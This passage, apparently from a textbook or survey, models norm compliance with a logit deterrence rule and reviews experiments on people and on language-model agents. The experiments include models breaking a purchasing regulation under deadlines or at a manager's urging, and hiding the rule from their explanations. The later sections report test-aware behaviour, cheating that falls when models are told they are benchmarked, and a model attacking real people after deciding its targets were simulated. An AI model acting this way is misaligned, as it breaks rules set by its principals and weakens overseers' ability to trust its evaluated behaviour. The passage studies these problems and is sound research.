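Here g is the gain, s the sanction, p the agent's perceived probability of detection, and m the agent's cost of breaking the norm (the fixed cost k of earlier sections). The parameter λ measures how closely choices follow payoffs. An agent with λ = 0 breaks the norm half the time regardless of payoffs, while one with a very large λ breaks it almost always when g exceeds ps + m and almost never when g is below that.

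### A worked fit

The rule is easier to fit in terms of log-odds, which follow a straight line:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = λ(g − ps − m).

Suppose the gain is 10, the sanction is 20, and agents violate the norm 73% of the time at a detection probability of 0.1 and 27% of the time at 0.5. The log-odds of these rates are almost exactly 1 and −1, so

λ(10 − 2 − m) = 1 and λ(10 − 10 − m) = −1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 8λ = 2, so λ = 0.25 and m = 4. The model then predicts a violation rate of 50% at a detection probability of 0.3, because g − ps − m is zero there. With no sanction, it predicts a rate of 82%, because the log-odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5.

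Measuring the violation rate under only one condition could not have shown whether the agent cares about the norm at all. The 73% rate requires only that λ(8 − m) = 1, which holds for m = 4 and λ = 0.25, but also for m = 0 and λ = 0.125, or m = 7 and λ = 1. At a detection probability of 0.5, these three agents would violate the norm 27%, 50% and 0.1% of the time, respectively.

With two conditions and two parameters, the model fits perfectly even if it is wrong. The test is how well it predicts conditions that the modeller left out of the fit. If each rate comes from 100 independent decisions, the 95% range for m is about 2.8 to 5.2, and the prediction at 0.3 is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. A rate of 70% in 100 new decisions at 0.3 would therefore count against the model. The prediction for no sanction is a weaker test because it lies outside the fitted range, and anything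 from 72% to 89% would be compatible with the fit. (A hundred runs of one prompt give independent decisions about that prompt, but they say little about how the agent would respond to a different wording.)

### Which data identify which parameter

The fit assumed that agents believe the stated detection probabilities. If they instead act as if every probability were half as large, the same two violation rates give λ = 0.5 and m = 7, and the predictions for a detection probability of 0.3 and for no sanction don't change. More data on different detection probabilities or sanctions would not distinguish a trusting agent with m = 4 from a sceptical one with m = 7.

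Varying the gain does separate them. If the gain rises to 14 while the stated detection probability is 0.5, the trusting agent violates the norm 50% of the time and the sceptical one 73%. An experimenter can therefore estimate the parameters in this order:

| Quantity | Data that identify it |
|---|---|
| Gain, g | The experiment's payoffs, if the agent cares about nothing else that the violation brings |
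| Randomness, λ | How steeply violations rise with the gain when there is no sanction |
| Norm cost, m | The gain at which the agent violates half the time when there is no sanction |
| Perceived detection probability, p | How far a known sanction moves that halfway point, divided by the sanction |

For the trusting agent, the halfway point is a gain of 4 without a sanction and 14 with a sanction of 20 at a stated probability of 0.5. The perceived probability is therefore (14 − 4)/20 = 0.5. This procedure assumes that introducing a sanction leaves m unchanged, which is doubtful because small fines lowered compliance in the experiment in the next section.

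A violation rate of 73% for a whole group could come from agents that each violate the norm 73% of the time, or from a group in which 73% always violate it and the rest never do. The fitted curve would be the same if the agents made no random choices but had values of m spread around 4 in the right way. In that case, λ would measure how much the agents differ, and removing habitual violators would lower the violation rate. If the agents were all alike, removing those caught would not lower it. Repeated observations of each agent in the same condition distinguish the two cases.

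### Measuring norms and norm sensitivity in people

Researchers who study people often have to estimate both the norm and how much people care about it. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber used different participants for each estimate. To measure the norm, they asked 199 people to rate possible actions on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" (scored −1) to "very socially appropriate" (scored 1). Participants could earn $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session, so they had a reason to report the shared view rather than their own.

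The actions came from two versions of a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split $10 with another. In the standard version the decider starts with all the money and may give some away. In the "bully" version both start with $5, and the decider may give or take. The possible final splits are identical, but the ratings are not:

| Decider's final amount | Rating if the decider gives | Rating if the decider takes |
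|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Krupka and Weber then assume that an action's utility is the value of the money it brings plus γ times its appropriateness rating. Keeping all $10 instead of $5 brings an extra $5 and lowers the rating by 1.67 in the standard version and 1.83 in the bully version. If utility is linear in money, someone who values a rating point at $2.90 weighs the extra $5 against a loss equivalent to $4.84 in the standard version and $5.31 in the bully version. They therefore keep everything in the standard version but leave the money equally split in the bully version. A model based only on final payoffs can't explain that change.

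In a logit model of this kind fitted to several experiments, people were consistently willing to give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately. A modeller needs this kind of stability to predict behaviour in a new situation after measuring only its norm. The ratings are also robust. In two experiments with more than 1,200 participants, König-Kersting (2021), in *On the Robustness of Social Norm Elicitation*, found much the same pattern when people simply stated their beliefs without payment. Even people who misunderstood the task gave sensible answers.

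Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms*, measured how much an individual cares about norms by using a deliberately pointless rule. Participants put balls, typically 100 of them, into a yellow bucket that paid 10 cents a ball or a blue one that paid 5. The instructions said that "the rule is to put the balls into the blue bucket", but nobody punished those who broke it. With 100 balls, someone who always followed the rule gave up $5. Among 1,090 people in five countries, many always followed the rule, many never did, and others followed it for some of the balls.

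The task is meant to isolate m by removing the sanction, but participants may still have feared one. When they asked whether anything would happen if they broke the rule, the experimenters replied only that the instructions contained all the information they needed. A cautious person might have taken that as a warning, in which case the task would measure perceived detection as well as respect for rules.

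People who followed the rule more in the ball task also gave more in a dictator game, with a rank correlation of 0.31 across 180 participants. The correlation was 0.51 in the United States and 0.42 in the Netherlands, but only 0.06 in Canada. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's *Norms Make Preferences Social* related an earlier task, built around traffic lights, to behaviour in four games. That task had a weaker correlation with giving in dictator games. The ball task is therefore useful for comparing groups but predicts an individual's behaviour poorly.

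Rule-breakers rated selfish splits as less inappropriate than rule-followers did, although both groups considered an equal split best. A modeller who uses the average rating for everyone will exaggerate how strict the norm seems to rule-breakers, and so underestimate how much they care about it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov recommend measuring the perceived norm, sensitivity to it and behaviour in the same people.

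### Norms for software that acts for people

Niszczota and Antoniou found lower ratings when a language model split £10 on a person's behalf, and the drop was statistically significant for eight of the 11 possible splits. Choices depend only on the differences between ratings, so lower ratings do not necessarily imply a stronger norm against selfish splits. The rating for keeping everything fell by about 0.10 and the rating for an equal split by 0.20, so the gap between them narrowed. A model whose choices followed these ratings would be slightly more inclined to keep everything than a person with the same γ.

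In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both sides with nothing and so works as a costly punishment. They rated rejection as no less appropriate when a language model did it on someone's behalf than when a person did it. People may therefore accept software as an enforcer even if they judge its own offers more harshly. Both experiments measured what people expect of language models, so they can help a designer choose a norm but can't show how sensitive a model is to it.

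### Calibrating to field data

Outside the laboratory, the modeller doesn't choose the conditions under which behaviour is observed. An agent-based model of tax compliance, for example, simulates many taxpayers who each decide how much income to declare. The obvious data for fitting it are audit records, which overrepresent suspicious returns because tax authorities tend to audit those. In an invented example, 10% of taxpayers file suspicious returns, and 40% of them evade tax, compared with 10% of everyone else. The true evasion rate is 13%, but an authority that audits only suspicious returns will find a rate of 40%.

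Comparing places with different audit rates can be worse. Suppose taxpayers in two districts have the same gain, sanction and λ as in the worked fit, but m is 8 in the more honest district and 0 in the other. The authority knows this, so it audits 10% of returns in the honest district and 30% in the other. The model then gives evasion rates of 50% and 73% respectively. A modeller who assumed the same m for both would estimate λ at −0.25, which would imply that audits encourage evasion.

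Random audits solve the selection problem, and random changes in the audit rate within each district would recover the true λ. Even then, taxpayers respond to the audit rate they perceive, so the modeller needs either a survey of their beliefs or variation in the gain, such as a change in the tax rate. Laboratory measures can help estimate m. In a Turkish experiment that Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe, participants repeatedly chose how much tax to pay into a shared pool, under a stated but unenforced rule to pay all their income. Those who had followed the ball rule more closely also paid more tax in the later rounds, though the correlation was only 0.22.

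### Revising sanctions while the system runs

A designer who can change the sanctions doesn't have to rely on historical data. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes a supervisor that adjusts the fine for speeding on a simulated ring road. The supervisor takes as given the agents' preferences, expressed as the largest fine each type of driver would pay to speed. In one example, 60% of drivers would pay up to 2, 30% would pay up to 3 and 10% would pay nothing. If drivers speed whenever the fine is within their budget, at most 90% will speed at a fine of 2, 30% at a fine of 3 and none at a fine of 4.

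These figures are upper limits because a driver who is willing to speed may be stuck behind a slower car. Any estimate of budgets from observed violations has the same problem, since drivers in a traffic jam can't speed even if they are willing to.

The supervisor also has to learn whether obeying the norm helps the system meet its objectives of short trips and few halted cars. It uses a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that influence it. The variables are the traffic conditions, whether drivers obey each norm, and whether the system meets its objectives.

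Suppose the objectives are met 95% of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 45% of the time when they break it. If half of them break it, the success rate is 70%. For the success rate to reach 90%, the violation rate v must satisfy 0.95 − 0.5v = 0.9, so it must fall to 10%. With the drivers described above, a fine of 3 might leave violations at 30%, which is still too high, so the supervisor should try a fine of 4.

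*Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, extends the method to two norms at once, a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. They ran 12 experiments with different norms and mixtures of four driver types. Each experiment had 256 possible sanction configurations, and the supervisor kept revising the sanctions until the system met its objectives often enough. In the hardest experiment, only three configurations were good enough. The best of six revision strategies, which estimates how much the violation rates of both norms need to change together, found one of the three after 12 revisions on average, while the other five strategies needed 21 to 52.

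Random search, trying configurations in random order without repeats, would take about 63 revisions on average. Dell'Anna and colleagues say it would have explored 98.8% of the configurations on average, but that is its worst case. The best strategy is about five times faster than random search, and the weakest is only slightly faster. In the easiest experiments, where over a quarter of configurations worked, all the strategies needed one to three revisions on average and random search would have needed two or three.

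The network learns correlations, which may not reflect cause and effect. If drivers obey the speed limit mainly when traffic is too heavy to break it, obedience will correlate with long trips, and the supervisor may conclude that it should encourage speeding. Including traffic density in the network reduces this risk, and the supervisor discovers some of its mistakes by trying the new sanctions. The experiments assume that the supervisor observes every violation and knows the drivers' budgets correctly, and that those budgets never change. They therefore test how well the supervisor finds good sanctions, but not how well it estimates preferences.

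### Fitting language-model agents

A language model's logits give the modeller data that people can't provide. A logit is the score the model computes for each candidate next token (a word or part of one) before choosing one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the difference between two options' logits as a scaled difference in utility. If a model has to answer "comply" or "violate" with a single token, one query can reveal the probability of each answer, which would otherwise take many samples to estimate. The method is less helpful for an agent that reasons at length first, because the final logits depend on the reasoning it happened to produce.

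The fitted λ also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For a single-token choice, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. The agent in the worked fit would then violate the norm 88% of the time instead of 73% at a detection probability of 0.1, and 12% instead of 27% at 0.5. This raises λ from 0.25 to 0.5 and leaves m at 4. Researchers should therefore report the temperature with λ, and state whether a larger λ means more or less randomness. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which estimates how much weight agents put on acting as they would want everyone to act, uses a λ that is smaller when there is less randomness. On that scale, the worked fit's λ of 0.25 would be 4.

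Logit models also have a more general ambiguity of scale. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* notes that multiplying all the expected losses and the amount of noise by the same number leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The worked fit avoids this by measuring m in the same units as the gain.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits a richer model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each language model played three games with a scripted partner, in which the players contributed to a public good, contributed to prevent a shared loss, or harvested a shared resource. The utility function weighs the agent's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and an environmental outcome. Other parameters account for noisy choices, short-sighted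 planning, discounting, a habit of repeating the last action and occasional random choices.

Estimating preferences, planning and noise in choice together matters because a low contribution could mean that the agent cares little about its partner or that it fails to think ahead. To help separate noise from preferences, Abels and colleagues repeated 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times. The joint model predicted left-out scenarios better than a model that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice.

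They also estimated preferences from 15 tests, ten established and five of their own, such as choosing how to divide money. Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their own and their partner's payoffs about equal weight in the tests, but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. The tests therefore consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves. The difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

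*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Yet, as the title indicates, the preferences failed to act as incentives. Accurate predictions within one kind of task are therefore weak evidence that a parameter will carry over to another kind.

Instructions didn't determine the parameters either. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the shared-loss game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely there, or the game may be a poor test, since harvesting less can both protect the resource and raise the agent's own payoff. The estimates also differed between models. Without instructions, the environmental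 weight in the public goods game was close to zero for Muse and Qwen but higher for Gemma.

Parameters fitted in one game predicted behaviour in another better than parameters fitted to a questionnaire did. A model fitted in one game usually predicted the agent's most likely action in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner that knew the agent's instructions. Fitting to the shared-loss game gave the best predictions of the other two games. A designer who wants to predict how an agent will behave under a norm is therefore better off fitting the model to a similar game than to a questionnaire.

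None of these games has a norm that agents can break or a sanction for breaking it, so the estimates don't include m. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and each set of instructions, and cite evidence that models' choices can change with the order of the options and the way a task is presented. An experimenter could test the effect of wording by fitting λ and m under one wording and predicting violations under another. If only λ changes, the agent will still violate the norm half the time when g − ps equals m, so the designer can still use the first fit to find the sanction needed to keep violations below 50%, but not below 5%.

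## Testing the deterrence model on single language-model agents

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve language models a rule they could break and, in most trials, set a fine for breaking it. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant on Slack and was told to find good value because budgets were tight. An employee asked which of five vendors should supply printer toner. A note from the legal department described a state regulation on buying from vendors certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

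The three uncertified vendors charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered within three days. The two certified ones charged $5,200 and $5,800, took at least a week and had slightly worse reviews. An agent counted as complying if it recommended either certified vendor. When the prompt didn't mention a regulation, no model recommended a certified vendor in more than 8% of trials.

The note came in three wordings. One was a command (the regulation "requires" certified vendors), one reported only that the state had enacted a regulation, and one added that following it was not mandatory. Each wording appeared both with no mention of enforcement and with a description of random audits and a fine. Each model ran 25 times on every combination.

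### The prediction and the results

The cheapest certified vendor costs $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so the gain from violation is $2,400. Under the deterrence rule, complying has the lower expected cost when the detection probability exceeds 2,400 divided by the fine. This threshold is 1 for a fine of $2,400, 1/2 for $4,800 and 1/3 for $7,200. The smallest fine can't make complying cheaper, because the expected costs would only be equal even if detection were certain.

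The prompts described the chance of an audit only in words, which Okamoto and colleagues convert into rough probabilities for their analysis. The last three columns below show the compliance rates they report, averaged across the twelve models.

| Fine | Complying pays above | Audit wording (assumed probability) | Prediction | Command | Report | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | – | – | Violate | 98% | 70% | 15% |
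| $2,400 | 1 | "unlikely but possible" (0.2) | Violate | 84% | 45% | 34% |
| $4,800 | 1/2 | "possible" (0.5) | Indifferent | 95% | 84% | 56% |
| $7,200 | 1/3 | "likely" (0.8) | Comply | 99% | 92% | 73% |

When the prompt states a fine, compliance rises with the size of the fine under every wording, as the deterrence model predicts. But wording also affects compliance, and the model predicts that it shouldn't. Most agents also obeyed a command when disobeying it would have saved money. A fixed dislike of breaking rules could explain this if it outweighed the expected saving of $1,920.

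Compliance over the whole grid varied widely between models, from 43.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 89.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance rate.

### When a small fine lowers compliance

The most surprising result, shown in the first two rows, is that compliance fell when the prompt mentioned a small fine. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the command when the prompt mentioned no fine, but complied only 34% of the time with the small fine, 86% with the medium one and 100% with the large one. The corresponding rates for Gemma 4 31B were 100%, 48%, 96% and 100%.

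We can see how badly this fits the deterrence model by calibrating the logit rule to Gemini's behaviour under the small and medium fines. With the assumed probabilities, the expected fines are $480 and $2,400, and the log-odds of a violation are 0.66 and −1.82, so

λ(2,400 − 480 − m) = 0.66 and λ(2,400 − 2,400 − m) = −1.82.

This gives λ = 0.0013 per dollar and a norm cost, m, of about $1,400. The fitted model predicts 99.8% compliance under the large fine, which is almost exactly right. With no fine it predicts 22%, but Gemini complied every time. Other guesses at the probabilities would change λ and m, but the model still wouldn't fit the results. As long as m is fixed and the agent expects no sanction unless the prompt states one, the model implies that adding a fine can only raise compliance.

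The paper's introduction says that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models, but its figures don't support that for commands. When the prompt added a small fine to a command, compliance didn't drop in five models. It fell by 4 to 21 percentage points in another five, but each of those drops could be due to chance. Only Gemini and Gemma had drops larger than chance would explain. Those drops look reliable, since they recurred when the note used "mandates" or "must use" instead of "requires".

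Rates fell for more models when the note only reported the regulation. Grok 4.1 Fast dropped from 60% to 8% and Kimi K2.5 from 93% to 40%. But this comparison isolates the effect of the fine less well, because only the version without a fine said that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of the regulation.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a well-known human precedent from Israeli day-care centres, where some parents collected their children late and forced a teacher to stay on. After four weeks of observation, the centres introduced a fine for twelve weeks. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall again when the centres dropped the fine. (Okamoto and colleagues started a fresh conversation for each trial, so their experiment can't show whether the effect on models would outlast the fine.) The human result isn't universal. Lateness fell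 when a French city later introduced a fine, having consulted parents, presented the fine as a response to the trouble lateness caused staff, and scaled it to the delay and the family's income.

One explanation is that a fine turns a prohibition into a price, so people feel entitled to break the rule if they pay. Gneezy and Rustichini favour another explanation, that people learn from a fine how severe the penalty is. The arrangement between parents and the centre didn't specify what would happen to latecomers, and parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was quite mild. An agent told only that a regulation "requires" something may likewise assume a serious penalty. Under the ordinary deterrence model, an agent that assumed an expected penalty of $3,000 would comply, then violate the regulation on learning that the true figure was about $480.

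The fine did not turn the rule entirely into a price, because the rule's wording still mattered once the prompt stated the fine. Under the same medium fine, Gemini complied 86% of the time when the rule was worded as a command, 66% when it was worded as a report and 12% when it was optional. The small fine also raised average compliance with the optional rule from 15% to 34%. The fine therefore displaced at most part of the agents' reluctance to break the rule. Okamoto and colleagues tested the price idea more directly by changing the word for the penalty. At the medium fine, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the note called the penalty a "fine" and 28% when it called it a "charge", but 60% when it called it a "surcharge", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial words invite violations.

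The experiment can't separate the price explanation from the information explanation, because the small-fine prompt introduced a low chance of an audit and a modest fine together. A follow-up could test each in a separate prompt. If compliance fell when agents were told only that audits were unlikely, they had probably been overestimating the chance of detection. If it fell when they were told only the amount of the fine, they had either expected a larger penalty or begun to treat the fine as a price. Asking a separate sample of agents what penalty they would expect from the bare command would help distinguish these last two explanations.

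The immediate lesson for designers is to avoid stating a sanction too weak to deter. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of the prompts of models like Gemini and Gemma. This works only while the agent can't find the figures elsewhere, and an agent with internet access could look up the regulation.

### Approval, peers and deadlines

The other experiments mostly kept the wording that reported the regulation and added a message from someone inside the company. In one, the procurement director authorised the agent to use whichever vendor made most sense and promised to deal with any compliance questions. Average compliance fell from 70% to 17% with no fine stated, and from 92% to 54% with the large fine. Grok, Gemini and Gemma never complied, whatever the fine. The director's promise didn't change what the company would pay if an auditor caught the company, so an agent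 minimising the company's costs should have ignored the promise, though it would matter to an agent worried about taking the blame.

A cost-cutting policy from the board had a stronger effect, and it contradicted the deterrence model in the opposite direction from the small fine. The policy told staff to put cost first when the expected fine was below the extra cost of complying, which is close to the deterrence rule. Under the large fine, complying is cheaper whenever the chance of detection is above one third, so the policy gave agents no reason to violate in those cases. Average compliance still fell from 92% to 29%. Agents seem to have responded to the general message that cost came first without working out what the policy implied.

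News of a fine elsewhere in the company had the reverse effect. When the employee mentioned that auditors had caught the Austin office, average compliance under the small fine rose from 45% to about 80%. Grok went from 8% to 92% and Gemini from 12% to 80%. Deterrence can explain some of this, since the news suggests that audits happen, and Austin's fine was $4,800, double the amount in the legal department's note. But at $4,800, compliance saves money on average only if an audit is more likely than not, so a single case would have had to persuade the agent that this was true of an audit described as "unlikely". The employee also said that the legal department wanted staff to keep the case in mind, which an agent could take as an instruction.

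When the employee instead said that Austin had bought from an uncertified vendor and escaped an audit, average compliance fell to 30%, though the drop was statistically significant only for Grok and Nemotron 3 Super.

Deadlines had the largest effect. Under the small fine, a message saying that the toner was urgent cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. Okamoto and colleagues call urgency a universal vulnerability. They also tried telling the agent to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request". This instruction raised Grok's compliance by an average of 76 percentage points across nine kinds of pressure, but GLM's by only 7. When the agent faced the deadline, the instruction restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash, and three models stayed at zero.

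In the urgent message, the employee also named both certified vendors and said that their delivery times were too long. No listed vendor could satisfy both the regulation and the employee, so complying meant recommending a purchase that the employee had already rejected. The compliance rate excluded any agent that replied that none of the vendors would do, because it had not named one. The deterrence model treats the deadline as making the gain from violation much larger than $2,400. Adding an expensive certified vendor with two-day delivery would show whether urgency itself makes agents break rules.

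### Three accounts of compliance

Okamoto and colleagues compare deterrence with two other accounts from the study of law. In Tom Tyler's legitimacy account, people obey because they accept an authority's right to make the rule, so the source of a rule should matter more than its penalty. In the expressive account, associated with Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams, law works by signalling what is appropriate and what others are likely to do. In a later version, by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, a weak incentive can also crowd out the wish to behave well.

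| Account | Results it explains | Results it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Compliance rises as the stated fine grows | The effect of wording; violations under the board's policy despite a large fine |
| Legitimacy | Some models obey commands whatever the fine | The drop when a small fine joins a command |
| Expressive | The effects of wording and of news about another office; the small-fine drop, through crowding out | Why five of the twelve models showed no such drop |

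None of the three accounts explains all the behaviour, and Okamoto and colleagues reasonably treat them as modes that a single model can show in different settings. The evidence for legitimacy is the weakest, because a model trained to follow any firm instruction in its prompt would behave just like one that respected the state's authority. An experimenter could distinguish the two by keeping the rule's text the same and changing only who issued it.

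The nearest thing to such a test used messages about community protests, media coverage and competitors' practices. With no fine stated, compliance averaged 94%, 92% and 80% respectively, against 69% for the regulation alone. The paper is inconsistent about whether these messages replaced the regulation or preceded it in the prompt. If they replaced it, informal pressure produced more compliance than the law. If they preceded it, the result shows only that adding a second reason to comply increased compliance.

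### Knowing violations, and whose gain

The agents rarely broke the rule out of ignorance. According to a language-model judge, the agent mentioned the regulation, the audits or the fine in 96% of 6,743 violations. Two other judges gave similar figures on a sample. In the trials without added pressure, though, the agent did not mention the rule in 7 to 27% of violations, depending on the model, and a company that relies on reading its agents' explanations would miss those.

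The agent mentioned the rule, so it knew about it, but that doesn't show that it broke the rule because of the saving. The agent didn't keep the $2,400 and wouldn't have paid the fine. The saving and the fine mattered to it only because the prompt asked for good value, so it may have broken the rule to please the employee rather than for its own gain.

Follow-up messages often changed agents' choices without changing the price, the fine or the chance of an audit. Under the small fine, when an employee objected that the regulation required a certified vendor, violating agents switched to a compliant answer in 67 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But when an employee reported that a manager wanted the cheapest option, eight of the nine models with results kept a compliant answer at most 15% of the time.

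A stricter test of deterrence would give the agent its own stake, such as a score that rises with the savings and falls with each fine. Even then, the effect of a sanction would depend on the goal in the prompt. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a later study, found that sanctions did not deter an agent whose profile included an instruction to create conflict.

### How much the numbers can bear

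Some trials produced no usable answer, so each rate rests on 15 to 25 trials, though Gemini must have had more in places, since one of its rates is 2%. An observed rate of 50% in 25 trials is compatible with a true rate from 32% to 68%. Gemini's fall from 100% to 34% is far outside that margin, but most differences of 10 or 15 points between single conditions are not.

Stating the chance of an audit in words makes the prediction unclear only for the medium fine. The small fine makes violation more profitable whatever "unlikely" means, and the large one makes compliance more profitable as long as "likely" means more than one in three. With the medium fine, the prediction depends on whether "possible" means more or less than 50%, so the result provides little evidence. A bigger problem is that the fine and the chance of an audit always rose together, so the experiment can't test the deterrence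 rule's prediction that a rare, heavy fine works as well as a frequent, light one.

All the results also come from one kind of purchase. Four models repeated the task with other items, from cleaning supplies to fire extinguishers, but at the same prices. Violation rates were usually similar for routine and safety-critical items, though Gemini's differed by 24 percentage points under the small fine. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for rules about privacy or safety, where a violation harms someone the agent can identify.

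A company could run most of the tested models itself, and all of them are much less capable than systems such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the small-fine comparison on newer models. The effect has therefore been shown to be possible, but designers should test for it in the model they plan to use.

### Awareness of being tested

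A compliance rate can also mislead if the agent suspects the situation is a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Okamoto and colleagues tried to prevent such suspicions by writing their prompts as casual Slack messages, but didn't measure whether this worked.

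An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can raise or lower its compliance. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work in a single environment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which the model attacked real people during a security test. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. An agent that believes no real person will be harmed may break a rule it would otherwise keep.

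An agent's belief about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

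Suspicion of being tested can distort comparisons between conditions as well as overall rates. Suppose an agent complies 95% of the time when it suspects a test of its honesty and 60% of the time otherwise, whether or not the prompt states a fine. If the prompt without a fine arouses suspicion in 20% of trials, the measured compliance rate is 67%. If adding a fine makes the task look more like an exam question and raises suspicion to 60%, the measured rate is 81%, and the fine appears to work. If the agent instead complied less when suspicious, the same fine would appear to backfire. In the purchasing task, the small fine exactly equaled the price difference, which a capable model might well notice. Experimenters can check for this by recording how often agents voice suspicion in each condition, although an agent may suspect a test without saying so. Comparing the results with similar decisions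 from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids relying on what the agent writes.

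## Testing compliance in groups of language-model agents

Agents in a group can see when others break a norm without being punished, and they can punish each other. Experiments with groups can therefore test parts of the theory that experiments with a single purchasing agent can't, such as which agents take on the burden of punishing and whether violations spread.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

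In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent gets 20 tokens, joins one of two groups and decides how much to contribute to that group's pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. Only one of the groups allows its members to punish and reward one another. Each agent also has another 20 tokens, which members of that group can keep or spend on punishments and rewards. A token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, and a token spent on a reward gives the target 1.

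If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7 = 0.23 tokens to its giver, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by withholding all 20. One punishment token from each of the other six would cost it 18 tokens, making withholding unprofitable. But agents can also leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding. If they all do this, nobody contributes and each agent ends the round with 40 tokens, compared with 52 if everyone contributes everything.

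| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | over 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
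| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The last five rows are OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini came closest to the self-interested prediction, with contributions that fell to zero. The three o3-mini rows weaken the case that reasoning itself lowers contributions. They differ only in the amount of reasoning, and the average contribution rises with it. All the other comparisons are between models that also differ in their training.

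Nobody told the agents to contribute, so withholding was a defection but not a violation of a stated norm. Agents from every model rewarded more often than they punished, unlike the people in the experiment that this one copies. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished and earned the most, 48.1 tokens a round, although Llama's contributed five tokens more. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each punishment token destroys four. With the same contributions but no punishment, Llama's agents would each have earned 51.2 tokens a round instead of 46.8.

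Later studies report different effects of punishment in these groups. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview never cooperated in a public goods game with punishment, but coordinated perfectly once they could send one another messages. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview therefore depends on the version of the game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the option to punish, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered them in four of nine models. Contributions fell most steeply in the models that punished most, though this may be partly because falling contributions gave them more to punish.

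*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a model trained to raise the reward of a whole group. The model's contributions stayed near the maximum throughout training with punishment, but without it they collapsed partway through and only partly recovered. A designer therefore can't assume that punishment will even raise a new model's contributions.

Agents that write their own rules seem to avoid peer punishment. In 30 runs reported in *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents that deliberated about rules for their society never proposed that one agent should give up some of its own payoff to punish another. They did propose penalties, but expected the simulation or an overseer to administer them. This solves second-order free-riding only if someone else is willing to administer the penalties. *CoopEval* (2026) compared four ways of sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas, and contracts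 and mediators did far better than repetition or reputation.

### A written ban and an enforced one

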